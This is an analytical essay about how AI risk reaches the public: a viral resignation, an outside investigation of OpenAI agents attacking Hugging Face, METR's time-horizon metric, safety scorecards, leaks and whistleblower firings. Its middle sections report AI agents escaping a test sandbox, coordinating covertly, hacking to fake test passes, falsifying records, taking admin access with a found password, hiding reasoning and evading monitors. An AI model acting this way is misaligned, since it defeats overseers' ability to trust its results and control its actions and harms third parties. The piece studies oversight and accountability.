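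Progress in AI was also unusually visible. The week before Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that its latest model amounted to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. This could help explain why AI researchers were frightened, but it explains the public reaction less well, because models had been improving for years and public attention jumped in a single day.

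By the time Coxon's post appeared, campaigners had already organised a political coalition and a group of people used to making videos about AI. The coalition's left-right declaration of March 2026 grew out of a January meeting at a New Orleans hotel, where about 90 political and community leaders met without publishing a guest list, according to Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026). In April an eight-week fellowship for online video creators ended in Berkeley. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that participants had to devote 60% of their content during those weeks to AI's effects on society.

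How much outside help Coxon had is disputed. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* says that he decided on his own to leave, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice, and that a network of researchers at nonprofits quickly amplified him. On 24 September the news site Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with him. Its evidence included two people with direct knowledge of the arrangement and an email of 9 September in which the firm tried to book him for an interview. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) contrasts this report with Coxon's answer of "Not at all" when the Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked him the same day whether he had worked with any third parties.

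That answer looks wrong if the report is accurate. Coxon gave the Washington Post a narrower answer, saying that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before posting it, and that he had gathered about 10 people in a group chat to help spread it. Neither he nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions.

An email from the day after the post can't explain why the post spread on its first day, although the firm, DEY., may have helped to get Coxon on television. The claim that DEY. had already booked interviews for Nate Soares to coincide with Coxon's announcement is more important because, if true, it means someone at the firm knew about the announcement in advance. Even that would show only that professionals helped with publicity, and campaigners routinely use such help without reaching 170 million views. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned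 AI Could 'Kill Us All'* adds that the report didn't challenge what Coxon said about the risk. DEY. has also worked for Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known critics of extinction warnings.

Some critics, including Bode, suspected that the industry was behind the alarm. Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) reported that the White House questioned the motives involved. But people in the industry disagreed with one another. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued against a broad slowdown, and Huang called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

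The coming midterm elections on 3 November explain the politicians' behaviour better than the public's. Candidates in both parties were already talking to voters about data centres, and a famous insider gave them something new to quote. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) had reported before Coxon's post that the issue didn't divide people along the usual left-right lines. An American election can't easily explain why newspapers in Argentina, Turkey and Greece carried the story within days, unless they were following American news.

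Chance may have mattered as well. A post that gets many shares in its first hour reaches more people, who share it again, so two similar posts can have very different audiences. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* reports that in February the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer got 33 million views for an article about AI replacing workers. He reached that audience without working for a frontier developer, and before the summer's hacks.

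The most plausible explanation for the public reaction seems to be the combination of a blunt insider, a serving colleague who agreed with him, and a real attack to point to. The reaction was probably faster because campaigners had prepared. But these explanations were worked out afterwards from a single case, in which several of the causes were present at once. They lead to different predictions, which researchers could check.

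| If this mattered most | Researchers should find |
|---|---|
| An insider as messenger | The same text persuades more readers when it carries an Anthropic researcher's name than a professor's |
| Recent incidents | The text persuades more readers who have just learned about the hacks |
| Visible progress | Attention to the dangers jumps after major model releases, even when nobody resigns |
| Campaigners' groundwork | Accounts linked to campaign groups produced most of the post's early shares |
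| The election | American coverage fell after 3 November, and fell further than coverage abroad |
| Chance | Near-identical warnings that start in similar conditions reach audiences of very different sizes |

One experiment could test the first two rows together. Researchers would show each person one of four versions of a warning, credited to an insider or an outsider, with or without mentioning the hacks. If the insider's version did better only when it mentioned the hacks, that would support the idea that Coxon needed both.

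However, this kind of experiment measures persuasion, and a post can spread even among people who think it is nonsense. To find out how this one spread, researchers would need X's records of who shared it and when. Musk, who owns X, had publicly taken a side.

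## Tests and reports by researchers outside the companies

When Jacob Coxon pointed to the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, reporters could say roughly how many AI agents had taken part because three outside researchers had spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the records. Such findings usually reach the public in stages. Researchers get access to a model or its records, examine what they are given, and negotiate with the company over what they may publish. They then release a report, journalists summarise it, and officials use it, sometimes after reading only the summary.

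A researcher who tests a product that anyone can buy doesn't have to negotiate with the company for access, but sees only what a customer sees. The researcher can't examine the company's logs or unreleased models, and the Hugging Face attack began with an unreleased model.

### Six days at OpenAI

During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July and agreed to an outside investigation on 29 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

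OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions, including how the agents had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide their actions. The agreement left out whether the attack was part of a pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were good enough. The investigators also couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI told them it had cut off its own researchers' access to the model too.

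OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The first batch had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators objected in their drafts that this was incomplete, and OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them a broader set.

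Nobody could read all the material in six days, so the investigators had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. Its reading contained mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and in one case it glossed over an agent's plainly deceptive behaviour. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, but wrote that they couldn't rule it out.

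The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They seemed to be attacking Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fake a pass. Some also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked output, though every case the investigators found was a small trial. In a shorter summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) added that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to fool an automatic scorer, so the attack is weaker evidence that AI systems already plot against people than some of the coverage implied.

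OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty and suggested changes of emphasis and tone, some of which the investigators made. The investigators wrote that they stood by their conclusions, but that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their judgement calls. Readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

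### How the press and officials used it

On the day the findings were released, Forlini (2026) used them in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* to correct a common media account that the agents had been after the test's answers. In November, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* still gave only the view of Hugging Face's investigators, that the agents were looking for the answers. METR's account of the motive is probably better, since its investigators could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from what happened on its servers.

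Other details also changed as accounts of the report spread. Forlini and Greenblatt both gave the permitted dates as 7 to 13 July, leaving out the eleven days before, though nearly all the transcripts did come from that week. By September Senator Richard Blumenthal was complaining of an audit limited to a single week. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) described METR and Redwood as independent testing organizations, and nine days later Axios called their investigation "incomplete and limited in scope". Both descriptions are fair, but a reader who saw only the first would trust the report more than one who saw only the second.

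OpenAI also used the report. When Representative Greg Casar demanded the agents' logs, the company pointed him to METR and Redwood's work, among other documents. Casar (2026) answered that "six days of supervised access is not public release". He cited the investigators' figures as evidence of how serious the attack was, and their list of limitations as evidence that OpenAI was still withholding information. Blumenthal (2026) asked whether the company had refused the investigators any information. Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee, opened an inquiry, mainly in response to OpenAI's own report and its redactions. Two lawsuits, one from a nonprofit and one from California's attorney general, later alleged that about 700 agents took part, the number METR and Redwood had published.

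In October, California subpoenaed OpenAI and got an answer to one of the questions the agreement had left out. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. No court has tested these allegations, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that they don't mean 80 confirmed attacks. But the allegations do suggest that the Hugging Face attack was part of a pattern.

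### What a time horizon measures

METR is better known for a chart than for investigations. The chart shows each model's time horizon, which METR researchers defined in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. They time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, give the same tasks to the model, and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

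chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and k is how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

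That doubling is easy to misreport. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) told readers that AI was "getting twice as good" every seven months, the usual figure at the time. But the figure refers to the length of the tasks. The table shows how one doubling would change a model's success rate, using the formula with an invented k of 0.86.

| Time the task takes a person | Success with a 13.5-hour horizon | Success with a 27-hour horizon |
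|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 94% |
| 5.4 hours | 69% | 80% |
| 27 hours | 36% | 50% |
| 135 hours | 12% | 20% |

The model's success rate rises at every task length but doesn't double at any of them. A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 27 hours, and doesn't mean that the model works alone for that long. An employer who needs an 80% success rate could trust this imaginary model only with tasks that take a person up to 5.4 hours.

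The exact horizons are also uncertain. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes one estimate with a range of 5 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so an estimate of 27 hours could mean anything from about 12 to 62. The trend is therefore much better established than any single model's horizon.

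Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score them, mistakes have few consequences and no other agents are involved. He also thinks that METR timed too few people, from too narrow a group. METR's November update partly addressed the first objection by adding open-ended work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so this weakness looks more like a lag than a fixed limit.

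### Grades for companies

Unlike time horizons, which measure what a model can do, public scorecards are meant to measure how well a model or its developer behaves. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which puts AI agents through 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance, but they may partly reflect the choice of scenarios. Developers can also train a model to pass a test once they know what is in it.

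The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades AI companies using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. No company got more than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human ability. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so low grades help its case, although it doesn't set them itself.

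A letter grade is probably most useful because journalists can easily report it and executives can find it embarrassing. It is less useful for predicting accidents, since documents can show that a company has a monitoring policy without showing whether anyone will notice an alert. OpenAI received its C+ seven months before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the company's monitoring didn't reveal the break-in until a week after it happened.

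### A hundred experts and a story

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains no new tests. A panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies reviews its drafts. It reports that models have become better at telling a test from real use, which is a problem for other researchers in this field because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would get misleadingly good results. The report's breadth makes it hard to dismiss as one faction's opinion, but it takes so long to produce that its conclusions quickly become outdated.

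*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a detailed story about the near future. It draws on trends, expert comments and role-playing exercises. In the story, AI systems take over coding in early 2027, then AI research itself, and become superintelligent by the end of that year. In one ending the AI systems kill nearly everyone, and in the other a small group of people stays in control. Unlike a chart, a scenario can show how one event might lead to another. But each added detail makes the story less likely to come true, even though it also makes it more convincing.

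In late 2025 the authors released a new model that put the automation of coding several years later than before. According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, their more recent forecasts again have very capable AI arriving fairly soon. Revising a forecast is good practice, but readers who remember only the title won't know that the dates have changed.

These forms of evidence depend on each other more than they appear to. foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, describes METR's chart as a key reference for the international report, and Witkin quotes *AI 2027* as calling METR's tasks the best available for predicting very capable AI. If METR's measurements are off, the expert report and the scenario could be wrong in the same direction, and a reader of all three may think three independent sources agree.

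People also disagree about whether events are ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario or behind it. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as in the period before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi considers this several months ahead of the scenario. Naam thinks that the scenario and extrapolations of METR's chart both exaggerate AI progress, because data on how AI is used inside OpenAI and Google show it managing much shorter tasks in ordinary, messy work. Outsiders can't properly compare the two cases, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures, which left Naam with little data on the company, and it redacted some of the findings behind METR's conclusions.

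### Access on the companies' terms

METR's Anthropic study shows that deeper access doesn't necessarily give the public more information. In an earlier case, METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether criminals could make one of its open models dangerous. METR stated at the top of its post that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Readers can take such terms into account when they are disclosed, but not when a company blocks a study from being published at all.

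The Hugging Face report appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One reader there praised the investigators but said that nobody should call their work independent, because OpenAI could edit the report and refuse access next time. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. Others replied that OpenAI had widened the access when asked, and that a limited outside report was much better than the company's own account alone. The second point is persuasive, because without the investigation the public would have known less about the agents' reasoning and members of Congress would have had fewer difficult questions to ask.

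Researchers can also find evidence of what AI agents do without anyone's permission. Blumenthal's letter describes how outsiders discovered nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had been using the site for weeks, and anyone could read the posts. Such discoveries depend on luck and on agents leaving public traces.

Researchers who test a model without the company's permission take a legal risk. Companies' terms of use generally forbid people to get around a model's safeguards, which a safety tester may need to try. A company can close the tester's account or threaten to sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to punish people who test in good faith and report what they find responsibly. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet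 the testers to stop criminals from claiming the same protection. This would help people who study products on sale, but it wouldn't give them access to a company's logs.

The lack of access to logs needs a different remedy. Shortly before the OpenAI investigation, METR proposed that companies record all such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own inquiry, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In September, Amodei and Altman went further by promising outside evaluators permanent access, but companies can withdraw such promises. Members of the House have proposed compulsory audits by government-accredited auditors.

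The LessWrong critic wanted powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The board can demand evidence and publishes its findings without the airline's approval. Its major investigations often take a year or more, and an AI company might replace a model several times in that period, so an AI version of the board would need to publish early findings. It would also need staff who understand the systems, and many of those people have worked for the companies.

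People often move between evaluators and developers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Kokotajlo both used to work at OpenAI. The 2025 time-horizon paper lists at least one contributor as affiliated with Anthropic, for work done at METR. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Gray Swan's tracker now ranks an OpenAI model first. None of this shows that anyone softened a result, and people who have built these systems know where to look for faults. Still, an evaluator who hopes to be hired by a company has a reason to be gentle with it. It would help to require waiting periods before such moves and to publish the test scenarios after a delay so that others could repeat the tests.

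### Who counts as harmed

In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro make the more basic complaint that the field tests for the wrong harms. They write that frontier developers design their own safety policies, which mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most of the policies, though not NVIDIA's or Cohere's, set no threshold at which a company must act because its model treats Black users worse in housing, jobs or criminal justice. Silva and Oduro also found that 78% of ethics papers discuss direct harm to society, compared with 11% of safety papers, and that 94% of the safety papers use automated metrics. Such metrics are unlikely to show what happened to someone whose rental application a model rejected.

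Part of the gap between ethics research and safety research comes from how the researchers sorted the papers. They put each paper in one class based only on its title and abstract, and they counted discrimination as an ethics topic but not a safety topic. A paper mainly about racist software would therefore count as ethics research, however dangerous the software was. Their point about company policies doesn't depend on this sorting, and it is stronger because those policies influence which tests companies run before release.

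Evaluators could reply that because there are few of them, they should concentrate on dangers nobody else is checking and leave present harms to groups such as AI Forensics and DAIR. That is reasonable for a small nonprofit like METR, but less so for a public scorecard presented as a grade of safety as a whole. The AI Safety Index does include current harms among its six areas. An evaluator that already has access to a model could also test for present harms with little extra work, for instance by submitting the same mortgage application under different names and comparing the answers.

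## Investigative reporting and disclosures by company staff

Outside evaluators such as METR mostly see what a company agrees to show them. Reporters can publish what the company would rather keep private, but they usually need an employee to give them a document or tell them what happened.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned, and people wondered why those who left the company said so little about it. On 17 May Piper (2024) gave a reason in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel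 Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had left without signing and believed this had cost him a huge sum.

Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. On 22 May Vox published documents that made it hard to believe he hadn't known. Altman had signed the 2023 incorporation papers that let OpenAI take equity back, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter that spelled out the threat. OpenAI had given some people only seven days to sign. When one man consulted a lawyer instead of signing, OpenAI warned him that he might be unable to sell his shares.

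On 23 May, six days after the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the ban on criticism. It made an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other, according to NBC Los Angeles. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered most past employees.

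This story had a clearer effect than most reporting on AI companies. Kwon said his team had noticed the provision about a month earlier, so OpenAI might have removed it eventually. But Altman's first apology dealt only with equity, and the company dropped the ban on criticism only after Vox had the signed documents.

It is less clear how much the change helped people speak. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how Kokotajlo and other insiders told the New York Times in June 2024 that OpenAI was racing recklessly. Kokotajlo had never signed the agreement, so he did not need the change to say this. He now runs a research nonprofit and still criticises the company. Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* noted that people who had refused to sign might not get their equity back, although OpenAI's message said it had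 not cancelled anyone's.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

On 14 August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages of rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to give false medical information. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules, according to the Reuters article carried by Global News. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about flirting with children after Reuters asked about them.

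Senator Edward Markey wrote to Meta that it had not revised the rules until Reuters' report made them public. He was slightly wrong about the timing, because Meta revised them after Reuters asked about them and before the report was published. A study that counted only what companies did after publication would miss changes like this one.

People outside Meta had already raised the alarm in April 2025. The Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots would have sexual conversations with minors, according to the Ukrainian news site 24tv, and Common Dreams reported a similar warning from the campaign group ParentsTogether Action. A company can describe a chatbot's responses to a tester as a malfunction, but that excuse is much weaker when its own staff have approved the behaviour in writing.

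Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation within days. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) demanded every version of the rules by 19 September and asked who had approved them. That September the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, ordered Meta, OpenAI and five other companies to explain how they checked their chatbots' effects on children.

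More documents emerged in January 2026 from New Mexico's 2023 lawsuit against Meta. According to Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026), one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that managers had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking. The week before, it had suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until new parental controls were ready. Reuters' story may have contributed to the suspension, but it had appeared five months earlier, and a trial was due in February.

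### The death of Adam Raine

On 26 August 2025, the New York Times reported that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide that April after confiding in ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI the same day. The reporting relied on conversations the family had found on his phone, not on a leak from inside the company.

OpenAI acknowledged that day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and said it would introduce parental controls, which it released about a month later. The timing strongly suggests that the case affected OpenAI's priorities, but the story and the lawsuit came out together, so their effects can't be separated. The Federal Trade Commission's orders came after both this case and the Meta story, so they can't be attributed to either one alone.

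### A leaked prospectus

The most prominent leak of autumn 2026 concerned a future danger. On 28 September, Wang (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs*, on a copy of Anthropic's unreleased prospectus, the document a company must publish to tell investors about its finances and risks before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic declined to comment.

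Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus gave the public new information about the company's finances. It also referred to "existential risks to humanity", and Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* that this was in line with what the company had been saying for some time. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had already joked on 10 September about how the lawyers would word a risk factor like "we might cause the end of civilization".

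Even the financial reporting needed correction. Reuters first reported that Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion on computing and infrastructure "in coming year". By 30 September, the text quoted in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026) read "in coming years", but the summary in The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) had changed the original wording to "next year". Figures in the Reuters story gave reason to doubt the early wording, which implied that a company with about $20 billion in cash and short-term investments would increase its spending roughly 70-fold in one year, from the $7.33 billion it spent on computing in 2025.

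A second figure became misleading as it spread. Nolan wrote that Anthropic was "burning cash" and had lost $42 billion in 2025. Wang had explained that about $34 billion of this was an accounting charge, not money spent on running the business. Nolan also gave the operating loss, which was about $8 billion.

Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that the prospectus, which Anthropic published on 26 October, confirmed Reuters' main findings. The published version contained more information about safety than the leak had. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) describes more than 90 pages of risk factors, including a disclosure that four Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. One model had used a password it found to become an administrator, then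 changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing included little about the risks to everyone else. That is a fair criticism of the rules on prospectuses, which exist to protect people who buy shares. But those rules still led Anthropic to publish details that it might not otherwise have published.

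The leak doesn't seem to have changed how Anthropic builds or tests its models. Some investors cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in October, but they did so after Anthropic disclosed financial details at an investor event, while AI shares in general were falling. The company went ahead with the share sale.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

A New York Times story published on 29 September, the day after Reuters' report on the prospectus, is a better test of whether exposure works for frontier risks because it described a specific failure. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) draws on emails, seen by its reporters, in which two employees told executives that nobody was monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models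 could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI said it took such concerns seriously and was slowing some development. It had already paused training of its most advanced models, and the day before the story ran, it announced that it wouldn't release a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its researchers' security concerns. As with Meta, the reporters' questions may have reached the company before it acted. But OpenAI had also just discovered that its latest model had broken through new safeguards and reached the internet, which is enough to explain both decisions.

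The same story includes a case in which private pressure worked. Researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose ChatGPT users' chat logs. The report made no progress until one of the researchers contacted friends at OpenAI, which then fixed the flaw.

### Do victims make exposure more effective?

| Disclosure | Main evidence | Who was harmed | What the company did |
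|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit terms, 2024 | Signed contracts | Former staff | Dropped most of the terms within six days |
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Internal rulebook | Children, none named in the rules | Removed passages before publication |
| Adam Raine's death, 2025 | His chat logs | A named teenager | Released parental controls in about a month |
| Anthropic's prospectus, 2026 | Unpublished prospectus | Nobody yet, from existential risk | Nothing traceable to the leak |
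| Warnings inside OpenAI, 2026 | Emails and staff accounts | Hugging Face and others | Had already paused training |

The table appears to support the idea that exposure works better for a documented wrong with an identifiable victim than for a future danger, although the victims differed greatly. Well-paid engineers are less likely to win public sympathy than a grieving family, yet OpenAI gave in to them just as quickly. Meta's rulebook named no victim, though Reuters published a companion story about a cognitively impaired man who died on his way to meet a chatbot he believed was real (Hendrix, 2025, *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*).

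The three disclosures that most plausibly changed something also had easy remedies. OpenAI could delete a clause that it said it had never used, and Meta could delete a few passages. Parental controls take more work but don't stop a company from selling its product. Existential risk described in a prospectus has no such easy remedy, because deleting a sentence wouldn't make people safer and slowing development could make a company lose its lead.

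Jacob Coxon's resignation showed that a warning about the future can get enormous attention without an identifiable victim. A victim may therefore matter less than a specific demand that the company can meet without giving up much. Five cases are too few to settle this, especially since they include some of the best-known stories about AI companies. Researchers could collect every story based on a leaked AI company document over several years, have someone who doesn't know the outcomes estimate how much each company would have to give up to fix the problem, and then check what each company did.

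### How reporters check what they can't inspect

Reporters can't run an unreleased model or search a company's logs, so they mostly check documents and what people tell them. Horwitz got Meta to confirm that the rulebook was real. Piper compared successive versions of the exit papers, read the signature pages and asked four experts in employment law whether the terms were normal. Frenkel and colleagues saw the messages of two employees instead of relying on the employees' memories. They didn't name the two, who weren't authorised to speak, but readers could still learn what kind of evidence supported the story.

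An authentic document can still leave the main question unanswered. Meta's rulebook shows what its staff considered acceptable, but not how often a chatbot flirted with a child. Willison (2025), a software developer, called such documents some of the best evidence of how these systems "can be expected to behave", which is a claim about expected rather than observed behavior. The New Mexico emails can also be read in more than one way. Newsmax's headline says that Zuckerberg approved sex-talking bots for minors, but one message in the filing says he wanted to block explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers.

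Claims about how a model behaves inside a laboratory are the hardest to check. In November 2026 Axios cited more than two dozen people at or close to OpenAI and Anthropic who said the companies were struggling to control unreleased models, some of which had hidden their reasoning. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Axios didn't name the employees. The number of sources makes it unlikely that the story was invented, but they may all have been describing the same few tests. Members of Congress called for action, and both companies said they were prepared to slow down. By early December, neither had made a change that can be traced to the article.

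Similar caution applies to numbers from inside a company. In September Axios reported that the two companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had got around monitors or guardrails. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) adds that most of the results were not public and that there was no known tangible harm. Outsiders can't tell how many of these incidents were like the attack on Hugging Face and how many were trivial.

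### What staff keep to themselves

OpenAI's 2024 reversal freed most former employees to criticise the company, but not to publish its secrets. This may be one reason insiders' warnings contain many probabilities but little evidence. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, could write on X that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, but presumably couldn't post the company's internal test results. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad that he could say so.

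OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. Wang said it told her she was fired for opening an executive's email, to which she still had access from earlier work.

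OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it had fired had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it didn't fire people for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement, which refers to a breach beyond what the three had described but doesn't say what it was. Outsiders can't judge who is right while OpenAI withholds its evidence.

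Representative Greg Casar said OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. But the fired researchers didn't claim to have exposed anything. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said their outside contacts were part of their work and denied being the source of a story in The Information about new OpenAI models that would be harder to monitor. Wang thought colleagues would conclude that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. They might conclude this even if OpenAI's account is true, because they can't see the evidence either, and there is no way to count the stories that reporters would miss as a result.

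David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned at about the same time and published an essay in The Atlantic. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him calling such resignations "something of a cliché". Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his argument that OpenAI fixes problems only after they appear and should learn from nuclear engineering and aviation. His examples included the Hugging Face attack and a "kill switch" that had failed to stop an agent. Readers already knew about the attack, so the essay mainly contributed an insider's explanation of why such failures keep happening.

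## What reached laws and courts

David Robinson could only urge OpenAI to learn from the nuclear industry. Nuclear operators follow safety rules partly because a regulator can shut them down. The rules for advanced AI are newer and weaker, and in the United States most are state laws. Legislatures publish dated drafts of bills and courts publish filings, so anyone can compare what campaigners asked for with what they got.

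On this evidence, groups without enforcement power inform policy. Campaigners sponsored California's first law on the most capable models, and a lawsuit against five developers relies heavily on news stories. But American legislators have mostly accepted demands for companies to disclose more and dropped those that would let outsiders stop the companies.

### A veto and a second attempt

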